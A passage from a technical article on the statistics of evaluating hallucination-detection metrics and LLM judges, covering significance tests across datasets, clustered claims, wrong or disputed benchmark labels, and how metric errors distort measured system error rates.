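Before the test, Hobbs and Hinson also limited their own choices by freezing the system and committing a stopping plan to version control. The test script would not start if anyone had changed the plan. The plan had four checkpoints, and a poor score at any of them could have ended the run. The claims ran in random order. Until the final score was fixed, the team looked at the overall score and the scores for each dataset, but not at the results for single claims. Before they saw the third checkpoint's result, they recorded a decision to finish the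 run regardless of that result.

The running average was 79.03 after 4,739 claims, 79.89 at the third checkpoint and 79.51 at the end. Without these precautions, a team could have stopped at the third checkpoint and reported 79.89. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of its own test, but the company released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score or run a paired test against another checker. Leaderboards would benefit from requiring claim-level verdicts for every entry.

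### New claims or a new dataset

The paired bootstrap resamples claims from the same eleven datasets, so it shows whether GauntletScore would probably still beat Reader A on new claims like the ones in those datasets. It doesn't test whether GauntletScore would win on a twelfth dataset, which is closer to what most users want to know.

To study that second question, a tester treats each dataset as one observation. GauntletScore's lead over Reader A ranges from +9.3 points on AggreFact-CNN to −3.9 on WiCE. If the eleven datasets were a random sample of tasks, the average lead of 1.66 points would have a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, nearly three times the margin from resampling claims, so the interval would include zero.

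That calculation assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and eleven values are too few to check this. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so the outlier on AggreFact-CNN counts only as the largest rank, however large it is. The ranks of the wins and losses are then added up separately. GauntletScore's six wins add up to 48 and its five losses to 18. With eleven datasets, the smaller sum must be 10 or less for significance at the 5 percent level, so the lead over Reader A is not significant.

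The simpler sign test only counts the datasets on which each metric wins. Demšar's table requires nine wins out of eleven for significance at the 5 percent level, but two equally good metrics would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 6.5 percent of the time, so a strict test requires ten.

For more than two metrics, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which compares their mean ranks. With k metrics on N datasets and mean ranks R₁ to R_k, the statistic is

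χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

For the seven leading checkers it is about 6.0, far below the 12.6 needed for significance. A follow-up test, the Nemenyi test, gives the smallest significant difference between two mean ranks:

critical difference = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

With q = 2.949 for seven metrics, two mean ranks must differ by at least 2.72 for the difference to be significant. The largest gap among the seven, between nimble-v4-max and nimble-v4, is 1.91. If the mean ranks stayed the same, that gap would be significant only with at least 23 datasets.

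The threshold is high partly because it covers 21 comparisons at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and likewise concluded that a ranking must account for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

With about ten datasets, significance tests miss many real differences, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two metrics are equally good. Demšar repeatedly compared learning methods on ten datasets drawn at random from forty. The signed-rank test found differences more often than a t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than either. He advises using as many suitable datasets as possible. Applying even a significant result to a new dataset requires assuming that it resembles the existing ones, and the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact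 were not chosen at random.

### Counting the datasets on which a metric is better

Many papers run a separate test on each dataset and count the significant wins. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this count tends to be too high. If two metrics were equally good on eleven independent datasets, the chance of at least one false win at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 percent.

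Their alternative estimates on how many datasets the evidence supports a win. It starts from each dataset's p-value, the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the metric were no better. The tester sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by N, the next by N − 1, and so on. The estimate is the number of products before the first one that exceeds 0.05.

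One of their examples compares two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, and two of the p-values were below 0.05, at 0.0046 and 0.0376. Multiplying the smaller one by 7 gives 0.03, which is still below 0.05, but multiplying the other by 6 gives 0.23, which is above it. The data therefore support the claim that Mate is better on at least one kind of text, but not that it is better on at least two.

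A version based on Fisher's method, which combines the evidence from several p-values, gives five for the same data because the remaining p-values were all fairly small. But it requires independent datasets. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and no real differences, it produced at least one false win 23 percent of the time, compared with under 5 percent for the stricter method.

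Demšar also objects that counting only significant wins ignores small but consistent differences. If one method beat another by a small, non-significant margin on each of 1,000 datasets, the count would be zero, although such a record could hardly be luck. The count is useful for showing how widely a result holds among the datasets tested, but it is a poor substitute for a test that uses all the differences together.

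### Claims that share a document

The calculations above that resample or count single claims assume that the claims are independent. Many are not, because annotators save time by labelling several summaries or sentences for each document. If an article mentions two people with the same surname, a metric may confuse them in every summary of that article. Ten such errors provide less information than ten errors on unrelated articles.

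With m claims per document, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results on two claims from the same document. Suppose the 80 inconsistent summaries in the SummEval example came from 20 articles, four from each, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 1.9, so the 80 summaries would give as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the interval would widen from ±4.6 to about ±6.2 points.

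Miller measured the effect on tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from either 100 templates or 10. With 10 templates, the scores varied more than three times as much, and the ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

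RAGTruth looks like the worst case of shared documents in LLM-AggreFact. Its original test set has 2,700 responses, according to *LUMINA* (2025), and six models responded to each source, so it covers only 450 sources. If the 16,371 RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact come from those responses, each source has about 36 claims. Even a ρ of 0.05 would then make RAGTruth's variance 2.75 times as large. But the dataset contributes so little to the variance of the average that the overall interval would hardly change. Sentences from the same summary also share a document in the two halves of TofuEval, and the sharing matters more there because the two halves together contribute almost a quarter of the variance.

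The remedy is to resample whole documents in the bootstrap, with all their claims, instead of single claims. Hobbs and Hinson resampled single claims, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The unit of resampling doesn't always matter much, though. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical text, tried resampling whole responses and then sections of them, and the endpoints of the recall intervals differed by at most 3 percentage points. Resampling whole sources also requires a reasonable number of them. With Qiu's 10 templates, intervals from this method still contained the true score only 85 percent of the time.

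### Variation outside the test set

A bootstrap reuses the verdicts from one run of each metric, so its interval doesn't account for how an LLM judge's verdicts might change if the tester reworded the prompt or the provider updated the model. In *HALLMARK*, the interval for one difference ran from 0.001 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its lower end was above zero, but by less than the results of hosted models had drifted between two rounds of data collection.

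Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included variation from the choice of judge model and prompt wording in the standard error. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. Adding claims makes this underestimate worse, because the confidence interval narrows even though the score still depends on one prompt. Variation across models and prompts matters less to someone who will use exactly the tested model and prompt than to someone who wants to know which model is the better judge in general.

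Repeated use of a public test set is another source of chance differences. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally good versions of a checker on LLM-AggreFact and submits the highest-scoring one. If their results were as strongly correlated as those of GauntletScore and Reader A, the winner would score about 0.6 points above the average of the 20 by chance, which is ten times the gap between the top two checkers in November 2026. The gain would be smaller for closely related versions, because their scores would be more similar, but a confidence interval for the winner would not reveal it.

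Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore only once, which rules out this kind of selection, but readers can't tell how many attempts preceded the other entries. A leaderboard could limit the problem by keeping its test labels private and publishing how many times each developer submitted. Occasional tests on newly labelled claims would also show how much of a leader's advantage remains.

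## How far do wrong or disputed human labels distort the comparison?

Confidence intervals account for random variation in which claims end up in a test set, but they are calculated as if every human label were correct. If a label is wrong, a metric's correct verdict is counted as an error and an incorrect verdict is counted as correct.

### How well annotators agree

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by how often annotators agree. Fleiss's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

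kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that gave a claim the same label, averaged over all claims. Pₑ is the share expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. As with Cohen's kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

If 90 percent of the labels are "consistent", annotators would agree on 82 percent of claims by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so actual agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of 0.5. If the two classes were equally common, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

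Tang and colleagues list the kappas for six of the nine datasets in AggreFact.

| Dataset | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|
| Wang'20 | 3 crowd workers | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DM) |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DM) |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | 0.53 |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers and 3 authors | 0.70 |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | 0.80 |
| Cao'22 | 2 authors and 3 graduate students | 0.81 |

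These figures are only roughly comparable, because some teams labelled whole summaries and others labelled sentences or single words. CLIFF's experts agreed with each other less than FRANK's crowd workers did, perhaps because the experts had to sort individual words into four categories.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, since annotators given the same instructions can make the same mistakes. XSumFaith has a kappa of 0.80 despite its conflicts with FRANK. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) judged about 17 percent of the labels in a sample from XSumFaith to be wrong.

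### Why a few wrong labels can cost many points

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, 900 of them truly consistent, and annotators get 5 percent of each class wrong. A perfect metric, which always gives the true verdict, would be compared with these labels:

| Truth | Labelled consistent | Labelled inconsistent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistent | 855 | 45 |
| Inconsistent | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |

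If a test set has 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and 5 percent of the labels in each class are wrong, a metric that judges every claim correctly would have a TPR of 855/860, or 99.4 percent, but a TNR of only 95/140, or 67.9 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 83.6 percent. With 500 claims in each class and the same 5 percent of wrong labels, its balanced accuracy would be 95 percent.

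The 45 consistent claims with the wrong label cause nearly all of the drop in the perfect metric's score, because they make up a third of the claims labelled inconsistent. Mislabelling inconsistent claims as consistent lowers the score much less. If annotators labelled every consistent claim correctly but missed half of the 100 inconsistent ones, the perfect metric would still score 97.4 percent.

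If labeling errors are unrelated to the metrics' own mistakes, they leave the ranking the same on average but shrink the gaps between metrics. They multiply every metric's Youden's J by the J a perfect metric would get against the same labels, which is 0.67 in this example, so a four-point lead in balanced accuracy shrinks to about 2.7 points. The ranking can change when some metrics repeat the annotators' mistakes more than others, as a metric trained on the same dataset's labels might.

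### Checking labels without seeing the models' answers

Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and compared their labels with the combined verdict of four language models, including GPT-4. Where the two differed, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. One label they overturned had marked a chatbot reply as inconsistent with its source. The reply called Hillary Clinton the nominee in 2016, which is exactly what the source says.

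The error rates were 6.2 percent in PAWS, 8.1 in VitaminC, 16.9 in XSumFaith and 21.2 in BEGIN. These percentages imply that the two authors overturned 84 of the 640 labels, fewer than half of those they rechecked. Models are therefore useful for finding suspicious labels, but their predictions shouldn't automatically replace those labels.

The corrections changed the ranking of nine models by AUC. GPT-4 rose from third to first as its AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on other examples from the same four datasets, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned some of the datasets' labelling mistakes. But part of GPT-4's rise came from the correction procedure, because a label could change only if a group of models that included GPT-4 had disputed it.

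The study also shows that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from oversight. On the disputed examples, the two authors had a kappa of 0.49 working separately and 0.85 after discussing their differences. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications had a kappa of 0.07 on 400 examples from the same datasets, barely better than chance.

### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues applied a similar idea to 14 benchmarks. They first gave a language model each claim without its document and discarded those it classified as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. This step removed about 42 percent of the claims, but the share varied widely between datasets. In trials on 100 claims each, it removed 85 from RAGTruth and 6 from REVEAL. Another filter removed a further 3 percent that nearly copied their documents.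 After balancing the labels and removing duplicates, the team had 1,749 examples.

Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every example and explained their reasoning. At least one of them contradicted the human label on 40 percent of the examples. To narrow these down, three LLM judges checked whether the model's reasoning covered the whole claim, matched its verdict and was sound at each step. Only the 344 cases that passed all three checks went to people.

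Two of the paper's authors read each case, spending about four minutes on each, and discussed many of the ones they disagreed on. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 cases in which the model was wrong. In one ambiguous case, the document and the claim used different nicknames for Manchester United, so the right label depended on whether the reader knew both. Others were ambiguous because the wording was vague or because it was unclear whether "1000" is an acceptable version of "1000.3".

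The ClearFacts test set contains the corrected examples without the ambiguous ones. GrayFacts contains the ambiguous ones, with their original labels. The table shows macro-F1 and rank for the top six of nine models.

| Model | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
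| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 |

MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind, a change that is probably too large to be due to chance. Its exact rank is less meaningful because it is only half a point behind R1-Llama.

Four models flagged the cases to be rechecked, so the selection may have favoured models that resemble them. If all four models' verdicts matched a wrong label and MiniCheck's didn't, nobody rechecked the label, and MiniCheck's correct verdict still counted as an error. The human checkers also read a model's reasoning before deciding, though they rejected it often enough to show that they weren't simply approving it.

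The GrayFacts scores show how strong this selection was. Random guessing would get a macro-F1 of at least 33 percent on any mix of labels, but o1 got 9.4. A simple explanation is that an example could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had contradicted its label, and o1 usually agreed with that model. Removing these examples was therefore bound to help o1 more than MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues suggest that different benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, but that would hardly explain a score so far below guessing.

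Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of this ranking to limit the bias. That removes the most direct advantage, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of the four, and R1-Llama is built on a model related to a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't related to any of the four and still came first, so its position is the most trustworthy result. MiniCheck was probably overrated on the original labels, but the study can't show by how much. Checking a random sample of the 1,405 unflagged examples by hand would have given a better estimate.

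The team also warns against applying its 16 percent rate of wrong or ambiguous examples to the full datasets, because of the filtering and balancing. Even so, the figures for AggreFact-CNN are worrying: the sample has 47 claims labelled inconsistent, while the equivalent set in ClearFacts has only 21. About half of GauntletScore's lead over Reader A comes from AggreFact-CNN. If a similar share of the inconsistent labels in that dataset's test split is wrong or disputed, that half of the lead is very weak evidence that GauntletScore is better.

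### Relabelling in 2026

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked labels in SummEval and in the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, using the versions in *TRUE*. Two authors reviewed the 141 summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71 percent of cases on QAGS and 87 percent on SummEval. With the revised labels, the models' accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 points, but the better model on each dataset stayed the same.

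This is weaker evidence than the blind check by Nahum and colleagues. The reviewers saw the models' verdicts and reasons, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote among five labels decided the case, and two of those labels came from the models under test.

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set. A language model's judgments conflicted with the original labels on 1,546 answers, and two of the authors reviewed all of these. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original ones. If each case is a whole answer, the number of answers with a hallucination rose from 943 to about 1,580, or 59 percent of the total. The team also checked 70 of the remaining answers and found over 98 percent of the labels correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several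 percent.

RAGTruth++, an earlier relabelling of 408 RAGTruth answers, found even more omissions. Its two independent annotators raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

The corrections to RAGTruth and AggreFact-CNN go in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues mostly added error labels, whereas Seo and colleagues mostly removed them, and in their small RAGTruth sample Seo's team found little to change besides seven ambiguous claims. The difference comes partly from the unit being labeled, since one overlooked detail makes a whole answer inconsistent. Yu's team was also stricter, counting anything missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. So some labels in these studies were probably judged wrong because the new annotators applied a different rule.

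The hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators missed distort balanced accuracy less than wrongly labeling sound answers as hallucinated would, because the missed cases fall in the larger class. But if the annotators noticed mainly obvious errors, a metric's TNR on RAGTruth measures only how well it catches obvious errors. On the new labels, 91 percent of the answers flagged by LettuceDetect, a detector trained on RAGTruth's original annotations, did contain a hallucination, but it found only 55 percent of the answers that had one.

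### FaithBench and deliberately hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a separate label, "questionable", for passages on which people might reasonably disagree. Its 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked passages in 750 summaries by ten language models. They also used "unwanted" for clear and unwelcome hallucinations and "benign" for true additions.

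Agreement between annotators, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was 0.75 for consistent and unwanted summaries alone, 0.68 with "benign" as a third class, and 0.58 with "questionable" as the third class instead. The annotators had already discussed their differences by then. When they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent, and most were close to 50. These scores can't be compared with the 75 or 80 percent that metrics reach on ordinary samples, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. If two metrics disagree on every claim in a dataset, exactly one is right each time, so their true positive rates add up to 100 percent, as do their true negative rates. Their balanced accuracies must then average 50 percent, however good they are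 on other text. The effect is weaker but still strong with five detectors and some easier summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to hard cases.

Newer results confirm that the selection of cases matters. Tamber and colleagues ran GPT-4o with one prompt on four datasets. Its balanced accuracy was between 80 and 85 percent on three ordinary datasets and 62.5 percent on FaithBench, where GPT-4o had helped to choose the cases. For FaithBench, they used the majority's label for each summary and left out summaries labelled benign or questionable, whereas Bao and colleagues had used the most severe label that any annotator gave. This change moved the scores of AlignScore, TrueTeacher and Vectara's open detector by less than two points each. Those scores apparently stayed near 50 because the cases were hard, not because of the benign and questionable labels.

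In the newer test, o3-mini had the best unaided score, 68.8 percent. It reached 84.0 percent when its prompt included nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. That method works well for testing new language models on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't work for an article that nobody has annotated.

Researchers still use FaithBench to rank judges. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) generated automatic tests for LLM judges and used them to rank 11 models. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the models' ranking on FaithBench. This is good evidence that the tests identify judges that handle contentious summaries well, but the judges could rank differently on ordinary text.

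### Correct, drop or keep

Correcting labels is the right remedy for plain mistakes like the one about Clinton. The people correcting them should not see the models' verdicts, and they should also check a random sample of undisputed labels. Benchmark builders can also test how sensitive their results are to label errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces *TRIVIA+*, a benchmark with three extra sets of deliberately noisy labels, and finds that such noise lowers detectors' performance.

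Dropping disputed cases makes the test cleaner but also easier. Tamber and colleagues published o3-mini's verdicts on all 750 FaithBench summaries, including 67 questionable and 84 benign ones. The same verdicts get different scores depending on how the scoring handles those 151 summaries.

| Treatment of grey labels | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop both | 86.7% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
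| Count benign as consistent, questionable as inconsistent | 78.7% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| Count both as inconsistent | 86.7% | 72.0% | 79.4% |

Dropping these cases adds about five points without improving the judge. Users can't drop such cases from their own text, so a benchmark that leaves them out should report the verdicts on them separately, as Seo and colleagues did with GrayFacts. Later work can easily lose the distinction between these cases and the rest. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reduced FaithBench's labels to hallucinated or not to match five other datasets, and it lists noisy labels and unclear boundaries between passages as remaining problems.

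The third option is to keep the annotators' disagreement in the labels. Atasoy and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank, who argues that disagreement often reflects real variation between readers and that researchers should model it. A tester could set the target for each claim to the share of annotators who accept it, then use the Brier score to compare the metric's scores with those targets. If two of three annotators accept a claim, a metric that scores it 0.6 would do better than one that scores it 0 or 1.

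This approach suits claims like the one about Manchester United, but not disagreement caused by careless labelling. Agreement rose sharply after discussion in both FaithBench and the study by Nahum and colleagues. Much of the initial disagreement therefore came from oversight. It would be better to let annotators discuss a claim first and keep only the disagreement that remains.

Even then, three annotators are too few to estimate how readers split on a claim. If readers are evenly split, the share measured from three of them has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and using ten only reduces it to 16. Having ten people label every claim in a large benchmark would be too expensive, but doing so for the 159 claims in GrayFacts would take about 106 hours in total, at four minutes per label.

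## Does a high benchmark score mean that a metric will measure systems correctly?

Even a perfectly labelled benchmark tests only how often a metric is right about single claims. Most users want to know how often a system makes unsupported statements, or which of two systems makes fewer. A metric with a high benchmark score can get both wrong, because its mistakes may not cancel out and may be more common for one system than for another.

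### Correlation across systems

Before *TRUE*, many researchers tested metrics on whole systems. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) notes that people use metrics to argue that one system writes better summaries than another, or that one summary of a document is better than another. System-level correlation tests how well a metric supports arguments about systems.

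The tester runs several systems on the same documents and calculates two averages for each system, one of the metric's scores (m) and one of the human scores (h). The result is the correlation between the two lists:

system-level correlation = corr[(m₁, m₂, …, m_S), (h₁, h₂, …, h_S)]

*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) calculated this for 16 systems and 100 documents. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use Kendall's tau as the correlation, because it counts how many pairs of systems the metric puts in the right order. Without ties,

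tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The table shows the share of inconsistent sentences that Godbole and Jia report for six systems in LFQA, the set of long answers to questions.

| System | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| WebGPT | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3 with documents, first set | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3 with documents, second set | 28.8% | 20.5% |
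| Alpaca with documents | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| Alpaca alone | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3 alone | 78.9% | 62.7% |

GPT-4-turbo orders 14 of the 15 pairs correctly and reverses only the last two systems, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. But it underestimates the error rates of all six systems, one of them by 16 points, and tau doesn't measure that. A metric could even get a perfect tau by flagging the right number of claims from each system but always the wrong ones. This is why *TRUE* rejected system-level correlation as a test of yes-or-no verdicts.

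*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) describes a partial correlation over single summaries, so *TRUE* isn't quite accurate when it cites the paper as an example of the older approach. The partial correlation first removes the part of the metric's scores and of the human judgements that depends on which system and news collection a summary came from. This also removes the differences between systems that a system-level correlation measures. The adjustment prevents a metric from getting credit just for telling XSum's summaries from CNN/DailyMail's, as BLEU probably did when *TRUE* calculated its AUC on the FRANK dataset.

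System-level correlations are also imprecise. Deutsch and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation of ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric, on SummEval's 16 systems with 100 summaries each. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human scores, since system rankings based on two random draws of 100 documents agreed only at a tau of about 0.8 to 0.85. Running the metrics on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human scores narrowed the intervals by 51 percent on average.

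A good correlation can also come mostly from easy comparisons. In LFQA the error rates run from 7 to 79 percent, and almost any metric could separate those extremes. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed papers and found that new summarisation systems typically beat older ones by about half a point of ROUGE-1. Among systems that close together, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human rankings. They studied metrics of general summary quality, but the same problem presumably affects factuality leaderboards, where the top systems are also close.

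LLM-AggreFact can't answer this question, because none of its datasets covers more than six systems. A metric that ordered six systems at random would get a tau of 0.6 or higher about 7 percent of the time. Godbole and Jia therefore consider such correlations unreliable and report them only for completeness.

Their figures are still a good argument for testing metrics on systems as well as on claims. On the six datasets where they calculated tau, Bespoke-7B had the higher average balanced accuracy, at about 77 percent to GPT-3.5-turbo's 72 percent, but the lower average tau, at 0.67 to 0.80. The difference in tau is about six pairs out of 90, which is too few to show that GPT-3.5-turbo ranks systems better. But it does show that a five-point lead in balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

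### Error rates that are too high or too low

Godbole and Jia studied five metrics from the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-7B and two MiniCheck models. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had similar average scores but often flagged different claims, especially where inconsistent claims were rare. A developer who reads the flagged claims to see what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the metric.

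The metrics also misjudged how often systems made errors. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent claims for six systems. Judging by the systems' labels, one GPT-4 system in ExpertQA looked for evidence after writing its answer, and the other looked before writing.

| Dataset and system | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-7B | MiniCheck-Roberta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TofuEval interviews, model A | 19.7 | 11.7 | 18.2 | 33.2 |
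| REVEAL, GPT-3 | 76.2 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-4, evidence afterwards | 22.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 | 86.3 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-4, evidence first | 20.3 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 46.9 |
| RAGTruth questions, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| RAGTruth questions, Llama-2-70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 |

The errors grow when a tester scores whole responses and fails any that contain a bad sentence. People found an error in 49.0 percent of one system's summaries of TofuEval's interviews. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19.2 percent of the summaries and MiniCheck-Roberta flagged 78.8 percent, although the two metrics' balanced accuracies on the dataset were only 0.3 points apart.

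The two ExpertQA systems have nearly equal error rates according to human labels, but GPT-4-turbo flags more than five times as many errors in one as in the other. It must have rejected at least 39 percent of the consistent claims from the system that looked for evidence after writing its answer, and at most 12 percent of those from the other system, so its TPR on ExpertQA depends on which system it is judging.

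On RAGTruth's questions, the judge turned a true gap of 1.7 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-70B into one of 14.5 points. If its error rates had been the same on both systems, the gap could only have shrunk, by the factor J. Favouritism towards a related OpenAI model probably isn't the main reason, because Bespoke-7B and MiniCheck-Roberta widened the gap even more. Some of the extra flags may be right, since later relabelling of RAGTruth found many hallucinations that the original annotators had missed.

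Godbole and Jia also checked how often the metrics ordered pairs of systems wrongly, and they used an unusual definition of "wrongly". They tested whether two systems' error rates differed significantly, once with the human labels and once with the metric's verdicts. A pair counted as wrong if only one of the tests found a significant difference. On this definition GPT-4-turbo got 26 percent of pairs wrong and Bespoke-7B 20 percent, on average over eight datasets. (The paper's own tables give an average of 23 percent for Bespoke-7B.)

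Many of these mistakes are false discoveries or missed differences. In TofuEval's interviews, the human labels show no significant difference between the systems in any of the 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo's scores show five. In the meetings, the human labels show five significant differences, and Bespoke-7B's scores show none of them. Reversals, where a metric scores one system significantly higher but people found it significantly worse, were very rare. The paper reports none, though its tables contain one, for MiniCheck-Roberta on RAGTruth's questions.

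The definition makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. If a difference has a p-value of 0.04 by the human labels and 0.06 by the metric, the pair counts as wrong even though the p-values are close. But the false discoveries matter to anyone who publishes a comparison, because a significance test on the metric's verdicts does not protect against them.

### Copying, paraphrasing and long documents

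A metric's error rates differ between systems partly because some systems copy more of the document's wording than others, and metrics tend to give higher scores to copied wording than to paraphrase. Godbole and Jia measured the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document, then divided the claims into five groups by that share. In summaries and long answers, the metrics caught only about half of the inconsistent claims in the group with the most copying.

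A system that copies whole phrases would therefore tend to look more reliable than one that paraphrases, even if both make the same number of errors. Developers usually want summaries to paraphrase, so a leaderboard that uses such a metric could rank the wrong systems higher.

Long documents cause a similar bias when a metric has to process them in parts. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B on whole documents and on 500-word chunks. On WiCE documents longer than 500 words, chunking lowered its TPR from 84.4 to 63.3 percent and raised its TNR only from 86.5 to 90.6 percent. The metric was more likely to change its verdict to "inconsistent" when a claim's wording came from different chunks. Chunking would therefore lower scores most for systems that combine facts from distant parts of a document.

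### The arithmetic of a measured error rate

A metric can report wrong error rates even if it treats all systems alike. The equation behind Youden's J gave the share of outputs that a metric accepts. For the share it flags, with e as the true share of inconsistent claims, the equation becomes

measured rate = e × TNR + (1 − e) × (1 − TPR)

A metric with a TPR of 89 percent and a TNR of 67 percent accepts 89 percent of consistent claims and flags 67 percent of inconsistent ones. If 10 percent of a system's claims are inconsistent, the metric flags 6.7 percent of all claims correctly and 9.9 percent wrongly, so the measured error rate is 16.6 percent. If 40 percent are inconsistent, it flags 26.8 percent correctly and 6.6 percent wrongly, so the measured rate is 33.4 percent. The metric therefore overstates the error rate of the better system and understates that of the worse one.

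The measured rate is correct only where the false alarms and the missed errors are equally numerous:

e = (1 − TPR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

For this metric that is 0.11 / 0.44, or 25 percent. Below that rate it overestimates, and above it it underestimates.

The formula accounts well for the opposite results that GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-Roberta gave on TofuEval's interviews, where about 20 percent of the sentences are inconsistent. GPT-4-turbo had a TPR of 96.3 percent and a TNR of 40.7 percent, which should give a measured inconsistency rate of about 11 percent. MiniCheck-Roberta had a TPR of 74.9 percent and a TNR of 62.7 percent, which should give about 33 percent. The measured rates for the six systems were 6 to 13 percent with GPT-4-turbo and 30 to 36 percent with MiniCheck-Roberta.

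### Correcting the measured rate

If TPR and TNR are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

e = (measured rate − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the measured rate of 16.6 percent, this gives (16.6 − 11) / 56, or 10 percent, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists call this method the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

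In practice a tester has to estimate TPR and TNR from labelled claims, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for it. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − e)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/P + e² × TNR(1 − TNR)/N] / J

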